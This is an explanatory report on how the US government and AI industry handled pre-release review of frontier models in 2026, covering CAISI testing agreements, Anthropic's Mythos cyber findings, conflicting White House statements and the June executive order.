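# How the AI industry has responded to government review of models before release, and what unclear rules have cost

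## What pre-release review is and how it reached the American agenda

Pre-release review is the examination of an AI model by a government body before the public can use it. The American debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Pre-release review covers both cases where the government can keep a model off the market and cases where it can only test the model and pass the results to the developer.

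For the first fifteen months of his second term, President Donald Trump and his advisers opposed nearly all federal checks on such models. In spring 2026 they began to consider reviewing the models, then changed course several times before the end of the year. Meanwhile, developers had to plan launches without knowing what sort of review to expect.

### From testing by agreement to permission

The lightest form of review is voluntary testing, in which a developer gives government evaluators access to an unreleased model. The evaluators report what they found, and the developer decides what to change and when to launch. A notice rule requires the developer to tell the government about the model, and perhaps hand over its own test results, but the developer can release the model without waiting for a response. Under licensing, also called preclearance, the developer may not release the model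 until the government gives permission.

China already requires approval before an AI model launches, according to Tech Brew's *The AI laissez-faire era may be over*. On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said he wanted models to reach the public after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in *Trump’s AI policies sound oh so familiar* (Nusca, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine may go on sale.

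A system that is voluntary in law can also become de facto licensing if, in practice, developers do not release models without the government's assent. This can happen when a developer has other reasons to keep officials content, such as government contracts or the threat of some unrelated legal power. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's alert on the executive order that Trump signed in June, called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the mechanisms behind it, including classified tests and a review window managed by the government. Whether a voluntary scheme has become de facto licensing depends on conduct rather than the scheme's wording. The most informative case would be a developer that released a model over an official objection and suffered no consequences.

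### Strict rules and unclear rules

Strictness and uncertainty are separate features of regulation, though the debate often treats them as one. Strictness is how much a rule demands or forbids. Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what the rules are, whom they cover, who decides or when they will change.

Car safety rules are strict but clear. Federal testers crash cars with dummies inside into walls, publish the data and set national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A manufacturer may not sell a new car that falls short of the standards, but its engineers can read them before they design the car. The June 2026 order is milder, but it is unclear. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it invites developers to give the government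 up to 30 days with any model above a threshold of cyber ability, which officials set through a classified test. A developer may decline, but it cannot tell from the published order whether its model is above the threshold.

Critics who object to strictness want the government to require less, while those who object to uncertainty may accept more rules if officials write them down and follow them. The two complaints are hard to tell apart in practice, because a cautious developer that cannot predict what officials will do may act as if the strictest version of the rules were already law.

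### The 2023 order and its revocation

The federal government has had a notice rule before. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

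Companies had to report their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

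Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, the order's reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Operators of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take between eleven and twelve days to reach the main training threshold. The thresholds left little doubt about whom the rule covered, because developers could calculate before training began whether a model would exceed them. But they measured computation rather than what the finished model could do, so they could miss a dangerous model that took less computation to train.

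The order's reporting section called for information "on an ongoing basis" and did not make companies wait for the government's reaction before launching a model. Later accounts sometimes make the order sound closer to a release check than it was. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, for example, describes it as telling companies to test models and share the results before release.

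Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the White House's message to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later he signed a replacement about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Platformer wrote that the new order effectively ended the testing requirements. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win favourable regulation.

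The administration kept this position into 2026. A presidential order of December 2025 promised a "minimally burdensome" federal framework for AI, and the White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, according to the consulting firm EY. Officials also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop state bills on AI safety and transparency, Platformer reported, citing Axios.

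### CAISI and its testing agreements

Testing by agreement continued after the change of president. The body that runs it began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him explaining that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He still kept the evaluations going and named the centre the industry's main government contact for testing and research.

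CAISI measures what models can do, especially in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, studies how to make AI systems harder to attack, and helps companies write voluntary standards. In December 2025, at the height of the hands-off policy, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* still described leading companies as bringing their most capable models to the centre before deployment "on a voluntary basis".

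Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

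Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with their own agreements on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can test whether a model is able to carry out dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives.

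NIST's two announcements give the centre no power to delay or forbid a release, or to make a developer fix what the tests find. The 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". A company that has not signed an agreement has no obligations to the centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, observed that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the government also did not disclose the detailed terms of the May agreements or any controls it might impose after a bad result.

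The centre is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, ABC News reported in November 2026. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. ABC News also reported that the centre was no longer publishing its research, and members of Congress had asked in August why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped appearing. In December, though, the centre's publication list at NIST included an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and a draft guide open for public comment. By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had decided that the government should call AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data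 centers*, 2026).

### Why Mythos changed officials' minds

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems before other models caught up.

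The technical evidence came from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they gave the model a program's source code in a sealed computing environment and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a weakness might lie, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a working demonstration. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one in the security-focused system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings.

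Finding a flaw helps defenders as well as attackers. Turning it into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a machine, is harder, and the models differed most at this step. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits from a set of flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

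More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched at the time, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could check only a small sample. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them, which gave some grounds for trusting the unchecked findings. By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The government was also gathering its own evidence. Platformer reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to search Microsoft products for weaknesses.

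For officials who had dismissed AI safety as speculation, this was a concrete threat to government networks, banks and power grids. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking; the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every frontier developer was pursuing. Anthropic had chosen to hold its model back, but under the hands-off policy, no federal rule required the next developer to do the same or even to warn the government.

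The White House soon opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to the model from roughly 50 organisations to 120. It cited national security and a worry that the company lacked the computing power to serve government users as well, which Anthropic denied. Biden's order was no longer in force and Trump had not yet issued his June order, so the objection did not rest on any published rule about releases. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, after what it described as weeks of close work with the government and others.

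Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, credits the change in policy to Mythos alone. Tech Brew also credits OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model and a change of personnel. Sacks left his post in late March, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who seemed more concerned with security, took over his role. He left only days before the Mythos announcement, so the timing doesn't show how much his departure and Mythos each contributed. Mythos probably gave officials a reason to change the policy, and the official most likely to resist the change had left.

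### The episodes of 2026

- Early May: The New York Times reports that the White House is discussing a formal government review of new models.
- 5 May: CAISI announces its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 6 May: Hassett compares the review of AI models to the approval of drugs.
- Later in May: The White House calls off the planned signing of an executive order on AI.
- 2 June: Trump signs the order, with a 30-day review window where an earlier outline had 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
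- By 9 July: The government has imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, and the company has had to suspend access to one.
- Summer: OpenAI restricts the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- 1 August: The deadline arrives for the June order's review framework, which the government does not publish.
- 29 September: The White House presents a new executive order and a voluntary accord with the industry, as reported by Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.
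- Early October: Trump announces a task force on AI, the subject of CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force* (2026).
- 12 October: News emerges of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- 8 November: The Associated Press reports that the White House has asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.
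- December: Bills that would make testing before release compulsory are still before Congress.

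## Conflicting White House statements in May 2026

On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that Trump was considering government oversight of new AI models. The White House was discussing an executive order to create a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight. One option was a formal review of models before release. Officials had described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence might all take part in the review, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the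 power to block them.

The White House would not confirm the story. *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (Shepardson, Alper and Shah, 2026) quotes an official who said that any announcement would come from the president and that talk of possible orders was "speculation". Officials gave reporters much the same answer for the rest of the week.

The National Cyber Director's office was discussing a separate framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Two people told Axios that the framework was fairly far along, and one said that work on it had begun before Mythos.

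### From Hassett's comparison to Wiles's reassurance

On Tuesday Politico reported that the White House was considering a system that could require developers to go through the government before releasing a model. CAISI announced its three new testing agreements the same day. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that people at the leading developers said they were cooperating with the White House, and attributes this partly to a wish to avoid "more draconian steps". The same people expected an agreement within weeks at most.

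Hassett made his comparison with drug approval on Fox Business on Wednesday morning. He said officials were "studying, possibly" an order that would give "a clear roadmap to everybody", and Bloomberg reported his remarks that morning in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). His wording was tentative, but the comparison implied that the government could block releases, which went well beyond getting access to models first.

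Wiles replied on X late that evening that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported the post at 10.59 p.m., less than 14 hours after Bloomberg's story on Hassett. Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, took the post as a sign that approval on the FDA model was unlikely. In the passages Mitchell quotes, Wiles praised "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" and promised that the best and safest technology would reach users quickly. Those passages do not mention Hassett, testing or approval, so companies had to infer the policy from her tone.

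On Thursday a senior White House official told Politico that Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted "partnership" with companies (*White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation*, 2026). The official described the supporters of regulation as a minority of "one or two people". But three people familiar with the plans told Politico that the White House was discussing whether intelligence agencies should assess models before wide release. One US official said this was partly so that the agencies could study and exploit the tools before Russia and China knew what the tools could do. Mitchell reported the same day that several draft orders existed and that some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts.

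By Friday the White House seemed less likely to make testing mandatory. The latest draft of the order would have expanded existing programmes for sharing information about cyber threats and let developers choose whether to take part, according to Bloomberg's *US prepares AI security order that omits mandatory model tests* (2026). Government approval of new models was "falling out of favour". Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) still listed three possible measures, but warned that none was final: one on cybersecurity, one on testing new models, and one that might require some form of licence or approval for the limits that developers place on government use of their models. In The Hill's *White House scrambles to tame AI fears* (2026), a former official in Trump's White House complained of "whiplash" and saw "no clear direction or leader driving the agenda".

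Hassett did not correct himself in public until the following Monday, 11 May, when he told CNBC that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (quoted in Bloomberg's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*, 2026). Trump had not yet decided whether to issue an order.

### What lobbyists could not find out

In Politico's *White House's 'lack of organization' has AI lobbyists fretting*, seven lobbyists and policy advisers said they had struggled to get details of the possible order. "There is no clarity," said one senior lobbyist. Another took "a degree of comfort" from Wiles's post but still could not tell what the White House hoped to accomplish. An adviser said companies were exasperated because they kept hearing different things about when the order would come and how close it was to being finished.

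Companies had contacted Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Hassett indicated on CNBC on 11 May that Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles were coordinating the policy, so the companies had reached at least two of the three. Axios reported that Cairncross's office had also met once with technology and security companies and once with trade groups in the week before the New York Times story. Bessent then wanted banks involved, and the White House brought financial firms into its meetings.

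The senior lobbyist still complained that officials were not "getting the right folks in the room". Politico does not report who the lobbyist thought was missing. The explanation given was that factions inside the White House held different views and that poor organisation kept them from developing a workable policy. Lobbyists have an interest in calling any process closed when they can't steer it, so the complaint should be treated with some caution. But the lobbyist also expected the factions to wait for a "final determination" from Trump. If that was right, more meetings with their members would not have produced an answer.

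Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation think tank, made a narrower criticism. He told Politico that the administration should ideally let people understand and comment on the proposals before floating them in public. The think tank's funders include Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

### The decisions that depended on an answer

Politico's account names no launch that a company postponed that week. But developers and their customers plan well ahead of a release, and each open question affected a choice they would have to make.

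| Open question | What companies had heard by 9 May | Decision that depended on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is review mandatory? | Hassett spoke of proof of safety before release. Bloomberg described a voluntary draft, and Mitchell a possible condition of government contracts. | Whether to build a waiting period into the launch schedule, and what date to promise customers |
| Which models does it cover? | Hassett referred to models that "potentially create vulnerabilities", without giving a threshold. | Which models to prepare for testing, and whether a smaller developer needed to prepare at all |
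| Which agency is in charge? | Reports named CAISI, the NSA and other security offices, and the Pentagon for models in government use. | Who would get access to an unreleased model, in what setting, and whether to hire staff with security clearances |
| What is the legal authority? | Tom's Hardware reported that the government had no existing power to require such reviews. | Whether to comply, negotiate or prepare a lawsuit |
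| When does it start? | Mitchell's sources thought Trump would probably sign at least one order within two weeks. Others heard different dates. | Whether to launch a nearly finished model at once or hold it back |

A developer that expected compulsory review to start in two weeks, rather than a voluntary scheme, had a reason to release early, perhaps with less testing of its own. These accounts contain no evidence that any developer did so.

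Even if the government lacked the legal authority to require review, companies had limited protection. One lobbyist asked Politico whether an order would even be legally sound. Biden had used the Defense Production Act only to require reports from companies, a much smaller demand than making them wait for permission. But in February, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the same law against the company, according to Tom's Hardware. A general counsel could reasonably doubt that a court would uphold compulsory review and still advise against being the company to test it.

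Making review a condition of government contracts would have amounted to de facto licensing for only some developers. A developer with no federal customers could have ignored the condition, but one with large defence contracts would have had to weigh its launch date against that income.

Politico reports, citing an adviser, that some companies were weighing whether to join voluntary testing so that they would be ready if a mandatory system came later. Uncertainty about the rules may have made them more willing to accept scrutiny. Politico does not name the companies, but they were presumably not the largest developers, which already had agreements with CAISI.

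### The industry's request

Politico found that the technology lobby had been "broadly consistent" in what it told the administration. Three lobbyists said they did not mind the government examining new models, as long as the review was voluntary and CAISI ran it. One lobbyist said the industry had always wanted CAISI as the first step, with more formal regulation "only if that doesn't get us as far as we need to go".

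This request would have changed little for the five developers that already had agreements with CAISI. The lobbyist also offered to accept formal rules later, but did not say how to determine whether voluntary testing had failed, or who would decide. Without agreed criteria, the industry could ask for more time after every disappointing result.

Part of the request soon became public. On 14 May a group of trade associations sent the administration a letter, reproduced in the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the associations represented energy, finance, healthcare, technology and electrical manufacturing, and that they asked officials to work with developers and operators of critical infrastructure on voluntary practices for developing, testing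 and deploying advanced AI. The signatories also wanted "immediate Federal action" on cyber risk.

Other groups wanted mandatory oversight. On 5 May the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared the proposed oversight with the rules for aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Its *White House Working Group on AI* (2026) called for a review process "with real teeth". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote to Trump on 11 May to commend the reported plan. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued that Mythos had made it necessary to move beyond voluntary oversight led by developers.

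The future of CAISI, the industry's preferred agency, was also uncertain. Within days of announcing the new agreements, CAISI staff were told to take the announcement off the web and were given no explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The White House and the Commerce Department would not say on the record whether the programme was continuing. A technology industry source described a struggle over whether Commerce or the national security agencies should do the testing. The industry had asked for voluntary review and a role for CAISI. Trump's June order made review voluntary but gave CAISI no role, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out.

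### Why companies that accepted testing feared an order

Castro gave Politico the clearest reason, which was that a government able to withhold approval could let one company sell a model while a competitor waited. Castro said a gap of "weeks or months" could matter a great deal. This was a realistic worry because the leading developers were close. Less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities. Under the CAISI agreements, a developer could still launch on its chosen day if a test was slow or unfavourable.

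Companies had also recently seen the administration act against one of them. In March, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal attacks and mass surveillance, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred its models from use on Defense Department contracts. Trump separately told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. The White House later objected to the company's plan to share Mythos more widely. The power to approve models under loose criteria would have given the same officials another way to pressure companies. In her line about winners and losers, Wiles addressed the fear of such pressure more directly than the question of whether review would be compulsory.

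The choice of agency also mattered because CAISI tests models and helps companies improve them, while intelligence agencies had their own use for a model that could break into computers, as the official who spoke to Politico acknowledged. A developer might be willing to let a civilian centre test its model but much less willing to provide it to an agency that hoped to exploit what it found.

Lobbyists increasingly believed that even a voluntary order might be followed by mandatory review, either because models grew more capable or because Democrats, who tend to favour AI rules, took control of the government. "You cannot avoid technological and political change," one lobbyist told Politico.

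Clearer rules would not have satisfied Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, who opposed mandatory review in any form. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while a language model's behaviour varies across a nearly infinite range of inputs. Lyons doubts that a government programme could certify a model as safe if its own developers can't eliminate its errors. He would rely instead on companies' reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs, and he cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that developers will act without a mandate. The example supports his case less than he suggests, because one developer's restraint is little evidence of how others will behave.

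Lyons also argues that approval costs protect established companies, which can afford them more easily than start-ups can. He recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. If Lyons is right, the largest developers should have welcomed Hassett's idea, yet the lobbyists Politico described wanted review to stay voluntary, possibly because licensing protects an established company only if it can be sure of getting its licence in time. In May 2026 none of the large developers could be sure of that, and Anthropic had particular reason for doubt.

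### Officials who had not yet decided

Much of what the lobbyists saw as disorder also fits an ordinary policy debate that reporters exposed early. In that case, officials were not hiding rules from the lobbyists, because they had not chosen any. White House spokesmen said from the first day that nothing was settled, and Hassett himself had said "possibly". On 4 May sources told Axios that proposals were changing often, and on 7 May Mitchell found officials still arguing about how strong the vetting should be.

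On this reading the leaks helped the industry, because companies learned of a mandatory option while they could still argue against it. By Friday the idea was losing support. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, a later commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that both the technology industry and other parts of the White House had pushed back. Their effects are hard to separate. If the senior official was right that only one or two colleagues wanted regulation, mandatory approval may never have been likely, and the lobbying may have changed little.

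Deliberation explains Monday's leak better than it explains Wednesday's interview. Hassett, the president's senior economic adviser, was speaking on television, and companies had good reason to take him seriously. The first corrections came from Wiles, who spoke in general terms, and from an anonymous official. Neither told companies which options remained open or when Trump would choose.

The industry was still waiting on 13 May, while the White House was focused on Trump's trip to Beijing. One industry source thought Trump might put off any decision on AI until after his summit there. Another told Axios that companies needed "some clarity" about how to handle the next breakthrough, and did not want to "recreate on the fly" a new process for each one.

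## The cancelled signing and the executive order of 2 June 2026

On the night of Tuesday 19 May, the White House gave companies details of an order that Trump might sign that Thursday, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. The order would let developers submit certain models for voluntary review by federal agencies up to 90 days before release.

The largest developers already knew some of this. From late April the National Cyber Director's office had met OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to hear their comments and red lines, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. The office's lawyer asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements as the meetings began, which may help explain why other lobbyists learned so little. The draft did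 not go through the inter-agency process, in which departments normally comment on an order before it reaches the president.

Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, report that industry officials had pushed for a window of 14 days instead of 90. One of their sources said the officials also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the review. Earlier in May, lobbyists had told Politico they wanted CAISI to run it, so the companies may not have agreed among themselves.

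### The cancellation

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing in the Oval Office the next afternoon (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Officials thought they had Sacks's support. Kratsios, Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, had briefed him earlier in the week, and he had told them he could live with the order, though he wanted a shorter window. These details come from a Washington Post account republished as *Silicon override* (2026).

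Sacks began raising objections on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he called Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", a White House official told Cai and colleagues. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before the scheduled start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The email to the guests said that details of a future date would follow.

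Sacks's main objection was that the voluntary scheme could turn into de facto licensing. He also told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow them down in the race with China. He added that even small updates to models might have to wait, and that a later administration could abuse the system. According to *Silicon override*, the officials who drafted the order replied that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not face delays, and that the order would not bind future administrations.

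The reply about future administrations is legally sound, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order. But a later president would still inherit a working test, trained staff and companies used to submitting their models. The reply about updates is weaker, because the draft did not exempt them and an update to a model above the threshold would probably be above it too.

Reporters disagree about who else intervened. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* also credits all three, and adds that they found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. According to Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), Musk replied that he had spoken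 to Trump only after the decision and still did not know what was in the order, and Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's call. The Post's chronology puts both calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had criticised the order to reporters. Sacks's role is therefore much better established than Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

Four people told Cai and colleagues that part of the problem was that several chief executives could not come at such short notice. That might explain a new date for the ceremony, but not why Trump criticised the text. One of Axios' sources thought the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

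The companies most affected had not publicly asked for the cancellation. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favoured the voluntary system. A senior White House official later claimed that all the companies had committed to comply with it. Negotiators had spent weeks reaching terms that leading developers would accept, but one call from a former official was apparently enough to suspend them.

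### Three camps in the White House

Two senior officials described the split to Politico. Sacks spoke for those who wanted the lightest rules. Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, mainly to keep them from China. Wiles and Bessent took a position between the two, favouring a voluntary system that gave the government a first look at new models. One of the officials said Cairncross was "stuck in the middle", trying both to satisfy the industry and to protect the government.

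This sketch is probably too simple. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reports that the Pentagon had played a secondary role in the drafting, and that Michael cared more about getting his own department early access to models. Officials who wanted a first look also quarrelled among themselves. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent had privately complained about slow progress and thought a top White House cyber official was not moving quickly enough. Lutnick had little to do with the order, partly because CAISI already gave his department early access to models.

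After the cancellation, Wiles led the effort to revive the order, with Bessent and Cairncross. Officials saw Trump as the largest obstacle, and one said that resolving the infighting "only matters if it gets Trump to yes." Some AI executives told WIRED they did not know what a new version might require or whether Trump would sign one. Several said their companies might not be ready to share models as early as 90 days before release.

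### Pressure for stronger rules

On 18 May, three days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had asked Trump for much more than the draft contained, in a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First. The letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. The signatories compared AI with aviation and nuclear power, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

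The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters on 22 May, the day after the cancellation. Kahn reports that 79 per cent favoured government testing of models before release and 87 per cent favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had already sent Trump the most detailed alternative in a letter of 11 May. It proposed to cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or any frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI. Affiliated companies would count together, so that a developer could not avoid review by splitting itself up. Reviewers would examine chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks as well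 as cyber ability, and CAISI would at least advise on the technical work.

The group wanted federal contracts to depend on a completed evaluation and "a greenlight for release". It also asked for mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act and, eventually, an office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties. Several other proposals would have limited the reviewers. Officials might have to step aside from reviewing a developer's models if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with that developer, a rule relevant to the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government would publish its methods and findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous details, and Congress would write the system into law.

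These rules would have been far stricter than the draft order. They would also have been clearer, because a developer could have told from its accounts whether the review covered it. But spending is only a proxy for danger, so a small developer with an unusually capable model would have escaped review.

### The signed order, step by step

Trump discussed the order with Sacks and White House staff on Monday 1 June and signed it the next day, this time without a ceremony. Some industry sources believed on Tuesday morning that negotiations were still going on, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

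Section 3 of the order, in the text published by the White House, deals with frontier models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, have 60 days to carry it out, in consultation with White House advisers and with the Commerce Department through NIST. The steps are:

1. **Classified test.** The agencies develop a way to measure the cyber ability of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no assured way to see how officials reached a result.
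2. **Inquiry.** A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. **Government access.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select organisations that get the model early, to help secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already done something similar with Mythos, but had chosen its own launch partners.

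The 30 days run up to the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not to the public. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than 30 days between handing over a model and selling it widely.

The signed order also doesn't specify what to do about a model that reviewers find dangerous. Mitchell (2026) had reported in *SCOOP*, before the planned signing, that the draft would put off this question. Under the order's terms, the developer could release the model anyway.

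Section 3 ends with the clause that mattered most to opponents of licensing: "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" such a system, as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), but the clause is narrower than that. Officials cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licence, but the clause does not stop them from using another law to hold a model back, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also gives companies no right to sue under the order, so a developer could not use the order to enforce the 30-day limit or the agencies' deadline of 1 August.

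### What changed in twelve days

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft that Trump refused to sign. The draft's review section is almost identical to the final order's. It includes the classified test, the NSA's role, the trusted partners and the 60-day deadline, and its licensing clause is the same word for word. A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for that clause. If so, they had got it into the draft before Sacks called Trump.

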